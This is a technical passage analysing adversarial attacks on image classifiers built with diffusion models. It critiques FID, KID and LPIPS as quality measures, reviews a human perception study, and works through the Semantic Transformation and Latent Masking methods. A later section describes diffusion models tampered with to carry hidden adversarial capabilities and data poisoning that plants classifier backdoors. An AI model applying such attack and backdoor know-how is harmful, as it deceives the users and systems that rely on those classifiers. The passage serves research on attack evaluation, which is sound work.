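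These attacks made the distance too large. Ghildyal and Liu did not test the opposite error, which would let someone pass off a visible edit as a small one. But Semantic Transformation minimises LPIPS as part of its loss function, so it searches for edits with low LPIPS scores. A low score after that search is weaker evidence that an edit is small than the same score from an attack that never used LPIPS. *R-LPIPS* (2023) offers a version of LPIPS meant to resist adversarial changes.

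### Realism: FID, KID and BRISQUE

FID starts by passing every image through Inception V3, a network trained on ImageNet, and recording 2,048 features for each. It then summarises each set of images by the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those features, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution. The score is the squared distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\left(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_2\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

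With a single feature per image, this shrinks to

$$\text{FID}=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2 .$$

If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on real images, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on attacked ones, the FID is (6 − 5)² + (2 − 1.5)² = 1.25.

FID compares only the mean and covariance of the image features, so it can be 0 for two different distributions. Suppose the values of one feature in the real images form a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If half of the attacked images had a value of 3 and the other half had 7, their mean and standard deviation would be the same, and the FID would be 0. *FLD+* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the FID between a mixture of four Gaussians and a single Gaussian is 0. Real features aren't Gaussian either, since *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) cites work in which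 the Inception features of standard datasets failed tests of normality.

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed KID as an alternative that doesn't assume a Gaussian. It uses the same features but compares images in pairs. The similarity of two feature lists $a$ and $b$, each of length $d$, is

$$k(a,b)=\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,a^{\top}b+1\right)^3,$$

and for sets $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the score is

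$$\text{KID}=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The score is the average similarity within one set, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the two sets. If both sets come from the same source, the three averages should be about equal, so the score should be about 0. The cube makes KID sensitive to skewness as well as to the mean and variance.

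BRISQUE scores a single image and needs no reference. For each pixel it subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding area and divides by the local spread:

$$\hat I(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+C}.$$

In undistorted photographs these values follow a fairly regular bell-shaped distribution, and blur, noise and compression change its shape. BRISQUE describes the values, and the products of neighbouring ones, with 36 numbers taken at two image sizes. A regression model fitted to human quality ratings turns them into a score, where lower is better. BRISQUE can catch smears and noise, but it doesn't check whether a face has the right features, so a cleanly rendered third eye would barely change the score.

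### Why small samples inflate FID but not KID

Take four images with one feature each, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are three ways to split them into two pairs.

| Split | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 4 | 297.5 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 1 | −121 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 1 | −176.5 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

Both pairs always come from the same four images, so the correct average score is 0. FID averages 2 because any chance difference between the pairs raises it, and it can't go below zero to compensate. KID can go negative, so its errors cancel on average. This makes it unbiased, but it is still noisy, and its individual scores here are very inaccurate.

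Bińkowski and colleagues showed the same effect on real data by comparing the training and test images of CIFAR10, which should have a distance of about 0. FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, while KID was already close to 0 with 2,000. They also proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

The bias is so large because FID has to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries. With 500 images, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 1,549 of the 2,048 independent directions, because there are too few images to vary in all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, proved that for Gaussian features the worst-case bias grows as $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) gives 50,000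 images as the usual minimum.

Using the same number of images for every attack helps, but it isn't a complete fix. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the bias also depends on the model that made the images, so one model can beat another just by having a smaller bias. Their remedy is to measure FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. In the simplest version, with $N$ images split into a third and two thirds,

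$$\text{FID}_\infty=2\,\text{FID}_{2N/3}-\text{FID}_{N/3},$$

which cancels the part of the bias that shrinks as $1/n$. Chen and colleagues cancel a further term, and with 10,000 images they match the accuracy that simple extrapolation reaches with 50,000. That is still 20 times as many images as Wang and colleagues used.

### The clean-image control

As a control, Wang and colleagues compared two groups of 500 unattacked face photographs and got an FID of 30.67 and a KID of 0.000. Both groups are real photographs from the same dataset, so essentially all of the 30.67 is small-sample bias, even though an FID that high would normally suggest that the images look rather unrealistic.

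An attack can score below the control's 30.67 if its images are compared with their own originals. The control compares photographs with *different* photographs, so its score includes chance differences between the two samples. When the reference set is the originals, the same accidents of sampling appear in both sets and mostly cancel, and an attack that changed nothing would score exactly 0. In the four-image example, suppose an attack adds 0.1 to each value in the pair {0, 3}. The attacked pair has an FID of 0.01 against its originals and 1.01 against the other pair, {1, 2}.

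Wang and colleagues don't specify the reference set in their description of the metrics. In their gender-classification test, the GAN attack LatentHSJA scored 28.64, below the control, which is some evidence that they used the originals. A score of 37 would be close to the lowest to be expected if the reference set were unrelated real faces, but if it were the originals, that score would mean that the edits changed the set's statistics more than replacing all 500 photographs with new ones would.

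KID has a smaller version of this problem, because it is unbiased only when the two sets are independent. A set compared with an exact copy of itself gets a slightly negative score.

### How far does FID agree with people?

FID follows human judgement fairly well when the differences are large. The paper that introduced it, *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), found that FID rose steadily as the researchers damaged images more. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) reports how often people failed to tell generated images from real ones, along with a Fréchet distance that uses features from a newer network, DINOv2. Across nine older generators, the distance fell from 1,301 to 306 as people's error rate rose from 9% to 39%. But the generator NVAE had a better distance than WGAN-GP (921 against 1,089) even though it fooled people less often (13% against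 17%).

FID is unreliable for faces generated by diffusion models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID gives these faces worse ratings than people do, and that the ImageNet features it uses are poorly suited to faces.

Small differences in FID mean very little. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) trained one model 25 times with different random seeds, scored each version ten times using 50,000 images per score, and got results from 33.59 to 35.69. Most of that spread came from retraining, which doesn't affect an attacker who downloads one fixed model. But scores for new samples from a single trained model still had a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is larger than the 0.05 difference between the two best versions of Semantic Transformation. Scores based on 500 images would be noisier still.

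An attack that targets Inception can also distort FID because, as Zheng points out, it corrupts the features that FID uses. The black-box form of Semantic Transformation does this, since its surrogate is an Inception V3 network and its loss rewards changing that network's output. Its FID may therefore overstate the damage a person would see. The score can't be entirely an artefact, though, because Wang and colleagues also describe the images as visibly deformed.

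### What people say when asked

*SCOOTER* presents the largest human study of unrestricted adversarial examples, with usable answers from 346 people on six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours: Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models. The target was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations, so the attacks had to make fairly large changes.

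Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could spot edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images, plus six attention checks, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They never saw an attacked image beside its original.

*SCOOTER* uses an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if there is enough evidence that average ratings for real and attacked images lie within 0.2 points of each other. Many studies would instead look for a significant difference between the two groups and call the attack imperceptible if they found none, but a study can miss a difference just by being too small. All six attacks failed the equivalence test, and the smallest gap was more than five times the 0.2-point margin.

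| Attack | Successful images (approx.) | Rating gap, real minus attacked | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 240 | 1.11 | 1,865 | 0.049 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 1,270 | 1.87 | 793 | 0.235 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 420 | 1.98 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 1,340 | 2.39 | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv (colour) | 910 | 2.59 | 548 | 0.074 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2,730 | 2.72 | 147 | 0.067 |

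The last two columns give the Fréchet and kernel distances (used in FID and KID), computed from DINOv2 features. The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in almost exactly the opposite order to people, and *SCOOTER* calls its low score for Natural Color Fool, the least convincing attack, "especially alarming". However, the sample sizes differ by a factor of 11, because each attack supplied only the images that had fooled the classifier. AdvPP has the fewest images and the worst Fréchet distance, while Natural Color Fool has the most and the best, which is the pattern small-sample bias would produce. The kernel distance, which doesn't have this bias, ranks AdvPP second. But it ranks ACA fifth when people rank it second, so the bias doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

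Measures of single images did poorly too. The team tested 15 that compare an image with its original, including LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR, against the average human rating of each image. For the three diffusion attacks, the best of the 15 had rank correlations with the human ratings of only 0.27, 0.10 and 0.14 (1 would be perfect agreement). This is partly because people were judging whether a picture looked edited, while the metrics measure distance from an original. For example, the team describe ACA's output as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, yet people found it the second most convincing attack.

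The study may overstate how easily people spot adversarial images, because participants knew that some images were fakes and had just practised finding them. Someone scrolling past a photograph would be less suspicious. But the gaps are so large that claims of "imperceptible" edits need much better evidence than a few well-chosen examples.

### Would a person still give the original label?

Under *SCOOTER*'s definition, people must give an unrestricted adversarial example the same label as the original image, but the study's participants rated only whether images looked modified. Those ratings don't show whether the label was preserved, because a clumsily recoloured lizard can look modified and still be easy to recognise as a lizard.

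Asking people to label the image checks its fidelity directly. Song, Kushman and colleagues did this with their generated digits, and about one in nine apparent successes failed the check. Automatic measures can't replace this step because none of them estimates the true label, written as $o$ in Dai and colleagues' definitions.

The omission matters most for face recognition. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the classifier's label changes from the original. But if an edit makes a portrait look like somebody else and the label changes to somebody else, the new label may be correct. A set of such portraits could still have excellent FID and KID scores, because they would all be realistic faces. To rule this out, a study would need to show people the original and the attacked image and ask whether they are the same person. It would also need a control with two unedited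 photographs of one person, since people make mistakes with strangers' faces even in unedited photographs.

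## How does fine-tuning turn a photograph into an adversarial image?

Semantic Transformation (ST) regenerates a photograph from its starting noise, then adjusts that noise, the diffusion model's weights, or both until the classifier's label changes.

### The loop

For each photograph $x_0$, Wang and colleagues do the following:

1. Invert the photograph in 40 steps to get its noise latent $x_T$, and make working copies of the latent and the weights, $\hat{x}_T$ and $\hat\theta$.
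2. Generate a draft image $\hat{x}_0$ from the working copies in 15 sampling steps.
3. Compute the loss on the draft, backpropagate it through all 15 steps, and update $\hat{x}_T$, $\hat\theta$ or both.
4. If the draft has a new label, generate the image again from the updated copies, this time in 40 steps. If the label is still wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The second label check is necessary because 15 and 40 steps produce slightly different images from the same noise, so a label that flips on the 15-step draft can flip back on the 40-step final image. The draft is used to compute gradients, and the final version is used for image quality.

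The number 15 is almost certainly the length of the sampling chain. Wang and colleagues attribute the limit of 15 to their graphics card's memory, and memory use grows with the number of sampling steps in the chain, not with the number of updates. Their wording is a little ambiguous, though, because they also describe running an "additional 15 steps of the fine-tuning process" when the label hasn't changed.

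On the first pass, the draft is a plain reconstruction of the photograph because nothing has been edited yet. If inversion errors alone cause the classifier to mislabel this reconstruction, the attack can succeed after a single update. Estimating how often this happens would require the error rate on unedited reconstructions, which the published results table does not report.

### Where the method comes from

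Most of this loop comes from *DiffusionCLIP* (Kim, Kwon and Ye, 2021), a method for editing photographs by text, for example from "face" to "angry face". It inverts photographs with DDIM, regenerates them, and fine-tunes the diffusion model's weights until the pictures have changed in the direction of the text, as measured by CLIP. ST keeps this procedure but replaces the CLIP score with a classifier.

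| | DiffusionCLIP | Semantic Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Match a text description | Change the classifier's label |
| What the loss rewards | Movement from one text towards another, according to CLIP | Difference between the classifier's outputs before and after |
| What the loss penalises | Pixel changes and, for faces, changes of identity | LPIPS distance |
| What the method tunes | Weights | Starting noise, weights or both |
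| Photographs per tuned model | Usually 50, and the model then works on others | One |
| How far it inverts | To a step between 300 and 600 out of 1,000 | To the last step |
| Sampling steps while tuning | 6 | 15 |

The low number of sampling steps also comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that six steps lost some fine detail but kept the person recognisable, which was good enough for computing a loss. Wang and colleagues cite this result and say that using more than 15 steps would give smoother edits and better images.

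Two of the differences probably hurt fidelity. Kim and colleagues stopped the inversion partway to save time, and found that reconstructions get worse the deeper it goes. With 40 steps each for inversion and generation, the LPIPS distance between a face and its unedited reconstruction was 0.091 when they inverted to step 300, 0.109 at step 500 and 0.120 at step 600. With only six generation steps, the distance at step 600 was 0.175. ST inverts all the way to the end, so its reconstructions should be somewhat worse than these even before the attack changes anything.

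ST also drops the identity loss, which Kim and colleagues computed with a separate face-recognition network to keep the person the same during edits such as makeup. When ST targets an identity classifier, fine-tuning lowers the loss by making the face look like someone else to that classifier. LPIPS is the only term that counteracts this.

### Working through the loss

Let $p$ be the classifier's probabilities for the original photograph, and $q$ its probabilities for the generated one. The loss is

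$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,D_{\text{LPIPS}}(x_0,\hat{x}_0)-D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they separate. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss pushes them apart. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda=1$. TRADES, a method that trains robust classifiers by keeping this divergence small between an image and perturbed copies of it, inspired the KL term.

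Suppose the classifier is 90% sure that a photograph shows person A, gives person B 5%, and spreads the last 5% over everyone else. The table follows this photograph through an attack, using invented but reasonable numbers. (The shares within "everyone else" keep the same proportions.)

| Stage | LPIPS | A | B | Everyone else | KL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0.148 |
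| Label has just flipped | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Well past the flip | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 3.90 | −3.60 |
| Badly distorted | 0.60 | 0.0001 | 0.9499 | 0.05 | 8.05 | −7.45 |

For the second row, the KL divergence is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.45) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.50) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) = 0.624 − 0.115 + 0 = 0.51. The loss is then 0.17 − 0.51 = −0.34.

An attacker wants the second row, where the label is wrong and the face has hardly changed. But the loss is much lower in the third row, where the picture is a mess. The KL term grows by about 0.9 × ln 10 = 2.07 every time the probability of A falls by a factor of ten, and it can grow without limit. LPIPS is bounded because it compares feature vectors of length 1, and even two unrelated photographs usually score below 1. In this example, $\lambda$ would have to be above 26 for the second row to have a lower loss than the third.

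If an implementation swapped $p$ and $q$, the KL term would have a maximum of $\ln(1/p_k)$, where $k$ is the label to which the classifier originally gave the lowest probability. With 307 people and a confident classifier, that maximum could easily be 10 or more, so the KL term would still outweigh the LPIPS term.

The gradient has the same problem. If $z_k$ is the classifier's raw score for label $k$ on the generated image, then

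$$\frac{\partial D_{\text{KL}}}{\partial z_k}=q_k-p_k .$$

For person A this is −0.02 in the first row, −0.45 in the second and about −0.90 in the last. The pressure to change the face is weakest at the start and strongest after the attack has worked. If the reconstruction were perfect, $q$ would equal $p$, the pressure would be exactly zero, and the attack could not start. Small reconstruction errors allow it to start. They also influence which wrong label it ends up with, since the gradient raises the scores of whichever labels have gained probability by accident.

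The edits stay small largely because the attack stops soon after the label flips and because each update is small. The loss contributes less. LPIPS affects the path the image takes to the classifier's decision boundary, where the label changes, but it would not keep the image near that boundary if the updates continued.

### The face experiment

The target was a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image classifier. Wang and colleagues trained it to recognise 307 people from 4,263 photographs, or about 14 per person. It correctly identified 89% of a separate set of 1,215 photographs, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. It has no "none of these" option, so if it doesn't identify a face as the correct person, it must label it as one of the other 306.

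They attacked 500 face photographs, each 256 × 256 pixels, from CelebA-HQ, a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits. The diffusion model was also trained on CelebA-HQ, so its training data probably included many of these photographs. That should make them easier to reconstruct than photographs outside the training data.

With access to the classifier's gradients, the results were:

| What the attack tuned | ASR | FID | KID | Average iterations | Seconds per image |
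|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise only | 100% | 37.93 | 0.014 | 7.72 | 37.10 |
| Weights only | 99.2% | 36.61 | 0.006 | 4.98 | 30.78 |
| Both | 99.4% | 36.66 | 0.006 | 4.96 | 30.78 |

The success rates barely help in choosing between the three versions. They correspond to 500, 496 and 497 successes out of 500, and an attack that continues until it succeeds should score near 100%. The versions differ more in the number of iterations and the image quality. Tuning the weights took about a third fewer iterations than tuning the noise, but each iteration was slower. Dividing the total time by the number of iterations gives 6.2 seconds for the weights and 4.8 for the noise.

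KID, a measure of image quality, favours tuning the weights by more than a factor of two. FID also favours it, but by only 1.3 points, and these are single measurements on 500 images with no error bars. Wang and colleagues prefer tuning both in their paper, for the best balance between quality and efficiency, but in their conference poster they favour tuning only the weights because that gives the lowest FID. The two versions differ by only 0.05 in FID, which is too little to choose between them. If anything, the near-identical scores suggest that the weights account for almost all of the effect when the attack can change both.

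Wang and colleagues also summarize the white-box attack slightly flatteringly in the conference abstract, reporting a 100% success rate and an FID of 36.61. Both numbers are correct, but they come from different versions of the attack. The version with the 100% success rate had an FID of 37.93.

For comparison, they ran two older GAN-based attacks. AttAttack, set to change a face's apparent age, fooled the classifier on 71.8% of images with an FID of 48.92 and took about 50 seconds per image. LatentHSJA succeeded every time but had an FID of 83.52. The comparison is unfair to LatentHSJA, a decision-based attack that had 1,000 queries instead of its usual 20,000. AttAttack is the better benchmark, and ST clearly beats it here.

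Face identity was a favourable test, however. The same attack worked much less well against a gender classifier.

### Why might changing the weights work better?

Kim and colleagues had already compared optimising the latent with fine-tuning the weights for text-guided image editing. They used the same loss for both, and found that optimising the latent couldn't turn photographs into images in styles the diffusion model had never learned. They reasoned that an edited latent still has to pass through the original model, which can only make the sort of picture it was trained on. Changing the weights removes that restriction.

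This explanation doesn't apply very well to attacks. An attacker wants the picture to stay a realistic face, so being limited to realistic faces should help. If this limit were the main factor, tuning the noise should give better images than tuning the weights, but Wang and colleagues found the opposite.

The route that the gradients take is a more promising explanation. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, write out the gradients for a sampler with $N$ steps. In simplified notation, with $x_N$ as the starting noise and $J$ as the loss, the gradient for the noise is

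$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_N}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdot\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{N-1}}{\partial x_N},$$

and the gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_0}\cdot\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{i-2}}{\partial x_{i-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{i-1}}{\partial\theta}.$$

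The gradient for the noise is a long product with one factor for each sampling step. Over 15 steps, growing by 20% at each step would make it about 15 times as large, while shrinking by 20% at each step would leave only about 4% of it. The gradient for the weights is a sum with one term for each sampling step, because the network uses the same weights every time. The term for the final step ($i=1$) doesn't include the long product, so the gradient for the weights always contains some clear signal about how to change the finished picture.

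The starting noise for a 256 × 256 image also has only 196,608 values, while the standard diffusion model for CelebA-HQ has about 114 million weights, which act at every step. With so many more values to adjust, it isn't surprising that the attack can find a smaller edit by changing the weights.

Some of these images may be "semantic" only in the broad sense, which allows invisible changes. The loss doesn't require a change that a person could name. Because LPIPS penalises visible edits, the simplest way to lower the loss is to find a change that barely affects LPIPS but strongly affects the classifier, much as an ordinary pixel attack does. Tuning the weights makes this easier, because the last few sampling steps control fine texture. Wang and colleagues describe their white-box edits as minimal and concentrated in a small area, which is consistent with this. One could check this by asking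 people to describe what had changed.

The advantage of tuning weights may not be a general rule, either. Dou and colleagues compared several methods on text-guided face editing, using 100 photographs from each of two face datasets and six prompts such as "old" and "smiling":

| Method | What it tunes | LPIPS (lower is better) | Identity loss (lower is better) | Match to the text (higher is better) |
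|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionCLIP | Weights | 0.175 | 0.901 | 29.93 |
| DOODL | Latent, full gradient | 0.183 | 0.914 | 28.76 |
| AdjointDPM | Latent, full gradient | 0.188 | 0.908 | 28.14 |
| Dou and colleagues' method | Latent, shortcut gradient | 0.134 | 0.790 | 32.18 |

Optimizing the weights works better than optimizing the latent when the gradient has to pass through the whole diffusion chain. With a better-behaved gradient, optimizing the latent works better on every measure. These results were reported by the developers of the better-performing method, and they measure editing rather than attacks. Still, they suggest that the noise latent did worse in ST because of how the gradient reached it, not because it is a bad place to edit.

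Dou and colleagues also found that style transfer preserved the original content better when they edited the latent at step 600 instead of the starting noise. This fits with DiffusionCLIP, which adds noise only partway. ST might stay closer to the original photograph if it also stopped partway, but an attack that starts later in denoising has less control over the layout.

### The memory cost

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results from every layer of the network. Ordinary training runs the network once per update, but ST runs it 15 times in a row and has to keep these results from all 15 runs until it has computed the gradients. This applies whether ST tunes the weights or the noise.

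For 256 × 256 images, Kim and colleagues report that fine-tuning through six sampling steps took 23 GB of graphics memory. They also tried a version that computes a loss at every step from the model's estimate of the clean image, so the gradient passes through only one step at a time. This reduced memory use to 12 GB, but each update took 1.66 seconds instead of 0.83.

Based on these two figures, each extra step uses about 2.2 GB of memory. Fifteen steps would then need about 43 GB, which would fit on the 48 GB NVIDIA A40 that Wang and colleagues used. This extrapolation is rough, but it is consistent with their statement that memory limited them to 15 steps. Backpropagating through all 40 steps of the final sampler would take nearly 100 GB.

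There are standard ways to save memory, such as throwing the intermediate results away and recomputing them when needed, but they take more time. Dou and colleagues use an approximation instead. With deterministic sampling, the finished image equals the starting noise minus a sum of contributions from the network, one for each step:

$$x_0=x_N-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_\theta(x_i,i).$$

Here $u_\theta$ is the direction in which the network moves the image at step $i$. To get a gradient for the starting noise, the method keeps intermediate results only for the first sampling step and treats later contributions as constants. To get a gradient for the weights, it picks one step at random for each update. Neither choice changes the forward pass or the image it generates.

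This shortcut is crude because it ignores how a change at one step affects all the later ones. Dou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the noise gradient is at most $\lambda^2\rho/(1-\lambda)$, where $\rho$ is the largest possible size of the loss gradient and $\lambda$ (unrelated to the weight in ST's loss) measures how strongly errors persist when the whole chain is recomputed. With $\lambda=0.2$ this is 5% of $\rho$. They don't measure $\lambda$ directly in the proof, but argue that it must be small because related methods for sampling all the steps in parallel converge after a few rounds. In their tests the shortcut reduced computation by about 90% and often gave better results than the full gradient, perhaps because it avoids the long product.

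They list adversarial images among the uses of their method. The memory limit that shaped ST in 2023 is therefore much less of an obstacle now.

### When the change to the weights is permanent

In ST, the altered weights are a by-product. The attacker starts again from the original model for every photograph, and the victim receives only the finished image. But DiffusionCLIP had shown that weights tuned on a few dozen photographs also work on new ones, so an attacker could tamper with a diffusion model once and then give it away.

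Beerens and Higham (2025), in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2 with a method they call CRAFTed-Diffusion. The user of a tampered model types an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a church", and gets a normal-looking image that a classifier is more likely to misclassify. No one edits the image or interferes with the sampling.

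Fine-tuning could change the weights by a total $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.05. The fine-tuned part of the model has roughly 870 million weights, so if the change were spread evenly, each weight would move by less than two millionths.

Ten tampered models, each aimed at one category of object, generated 100 images per category. The table shows how often an Inception V3 classifier recognised the images correctly, along with the FID between each tampered model's images and those of the original model. The last column gives the FID for the same category under the nine models aimed at other categories.

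| Category | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, tampered model | FID, tampered model | FID, other nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench (a fish) | 90% | 3% | 90 | 30–48 |
| English springer | 98% | 28% | 104 | 37–52 |
| Cassette player | 42% | 26% | 76 | 47–58 |
| Chain saw | 94% | 87% | 125 | 83–96 |
| Church | 94% | 83% | 50 | 24–36 |
| French horn | 100% | 98% | 70 | 45–53 |
| Garbage truck | 87% | 75% | 68 | 42–55 |
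| Gas pump | 62% | 40% | 75 | 49–65 |
| Golf ball | 97% | 81% | 105 | 38–61 |
| Parachute | 69% | 63% | 54 | 29–39 |

The tampered models lowered average classification accuracy across all ten categories from 83% to 58%. The fish and the dog account for more than 60% of that drop, while the French horn attack had almost no effect. Beerens and Higham write that the models cause misclassification "at a high rate", which is true of the fish and the dog but not of every category. They suggest that some categories would need a larger change to the weights, which might lower the image quality.

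The side effects on other categories were mostly small, as they report, but the model aimed at chain saws cut accuracy on cassette players from 42% to 29%, nearly as much as the model built for cassette players did. The attack is "targeted" only in that the attacker chooses which category is misclassified, not which wrong label it gets.

The claim that the attack preserves image quality is harder to judge. Beerens and Higham could not tell the tampered images from the originals by eye, but they ran no study with other people. Both models started from the same random noise, so an unaltered model would have an FID of 0. In every category, the attack raised FID well above the range for the other nine models. But 100 images is a very small sample for FID, and an attack on Inception V3 can distort the score. The accuracy figures show only that the images fool the classifier used in the tampering,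 because the experiment did not test them on any other.

An attacker can also compromise a classifier through its training data. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.5 on poisoned images so that a classifier later trained on the model's output learns a backdoor, a hidden tendency to make mistakes when a particular pattern appears. The poisoned model's image-quality scores were close to those of a clean model fine-tuned the same way.

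## How does latent masking move features from one image into another?

Latent Masking (LM) starts with a *source* photograph, which the attacker wants the classifier to mislabel, and a *donor* photograph of somebody else. It copies part of the donor's noise latent into the source's, and the diffusion model turns the mixture into a face. The attacker decides which part to copy by computing a map of the areas that most influence the classifier.

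### Mapping what matters to the classifier

Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of map. The better known is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of coarse grids, called feature maps, which respond to things like parts of objects. Grad-CAM gives each feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average effect of its values on the raw score $y^c$ for a class $c$:

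$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets any negative values to zero (the ReLU function):

$$L^c=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

With just two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, the calculation might be

$$\text{ReLU}\left(0.5\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}-0.2\begin{bmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{bmatrix}\right)=\text{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.6\\-0.2&1.0\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.0\end{bmatrix}.$$

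The bottom-right corner contributes most to the class. Negative values probably belong to other classes, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the intended object.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 outputs an 8 × 8 grid for a 256 × 256 image, so each value covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

The other kind of map comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. The obvious way to measure a pixel's importance is the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel, but this can miss things. Take the function $f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x=2$. The output is 1, but a small change to $x$ has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the input seems irrelevant. Srinivas and Fleuret account for the rest of the output with the network's biases $b$,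 the constants that neurons add to their inputs. For a network built from ReLUs, the following is exact:

$$f(x)=\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}x+\nabla_b f(x)^{\top}b .$$

In the example, the input term is 0 and the bias term is 1. In a convolutional layer, each bias term also has a position in the image, so it can serve as a map. The full-gradient saliency map, FullGrad, adds up the maps from the input and from every channel $c$ of every layer $l$:

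$$S(x)=\psi\big(\nabla_x f(x)\odot x\big)+\sum_l\sum_{c}\psi\big(f^{b}_{l,c}(x)\big).$$

Here $f^b_{l,c}$ is the bias term for one channel, $\odot$ multiplies position by position, and $\psi$ takes absolute values, rescales them and resizes the map to fit the image. The resulting map follows the outlines of objects more closely than Grad-CAM does.

LM uses SimpleFullGrad, a simplified version of FullGrad. According to the method's reference code, Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps*, this version omits the biases and adds up only the gradient maps from each layer. The exact accounting above therefore doesn't apply to LM's masks.

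### The algorithm

For each source photograph, Wang and colleagues do the following:

1. Pick a random donor with a different label. The target classifier must label both photographs correctly.
2. Invert both photographs in 40 steps to get their noise latents, $x_T^s$ for the source and $x_T^d$ for the donor.
3. Compute an importance map for each photograph, $m_s$ and $m_d$, and merge the colour channels into one.
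4. Build a mask $\hat m$ from the largest values of $|m_s|$, $|m_d|$ or $|m_s|+|m_d|$. A threshold $\delta$ sets how many values to keep.
5. Mix the two latents:

$$\hat{x}_T=(1-\hat m)\odot x_T^s+\hat m\odot x_T^d .$$

6. Generate an image from $\hat{x}_T$ in 40 steps. If its label differs from the source's, stop. Otherwise lower $\delta$ and go back to step 4.

The source's map marks the features that identify the source, so a mask built from it removes them. A mask built from the donor's map brings in the features that make the donor recognisable. A mask built from the sum of the two maps does some of both. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) instead uses importance maps to protect the important regions while it perturbs the rest.

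The rule for lowering the threshold is

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-\max\left(\gamma\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_y},\;1\right),$$

where $z_y$ is the classifier's raw score for the original label and $\max_{i\neq y}z_i$ is the highest score for any other label. Wang and colleagues call $\gamma$ a constant but don't give its value. If it were 10, scores of 12 and 4 would lower the threshold by 6.7 points, while scores of 12 and 11 would lower it by the minimum of 1. The steps get smaller as the label gets closer to flipping.

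### Does the mask grow or shrink?

The written description of the threshold is inconsistent. In it, the mask keeps the largest $\delta$ per cent of the values and sets the others to zero, but the loop starts at $\delta=100$ and counts down. Taken literally, this means the mask would start by covering the whole image and shrink after every failure.

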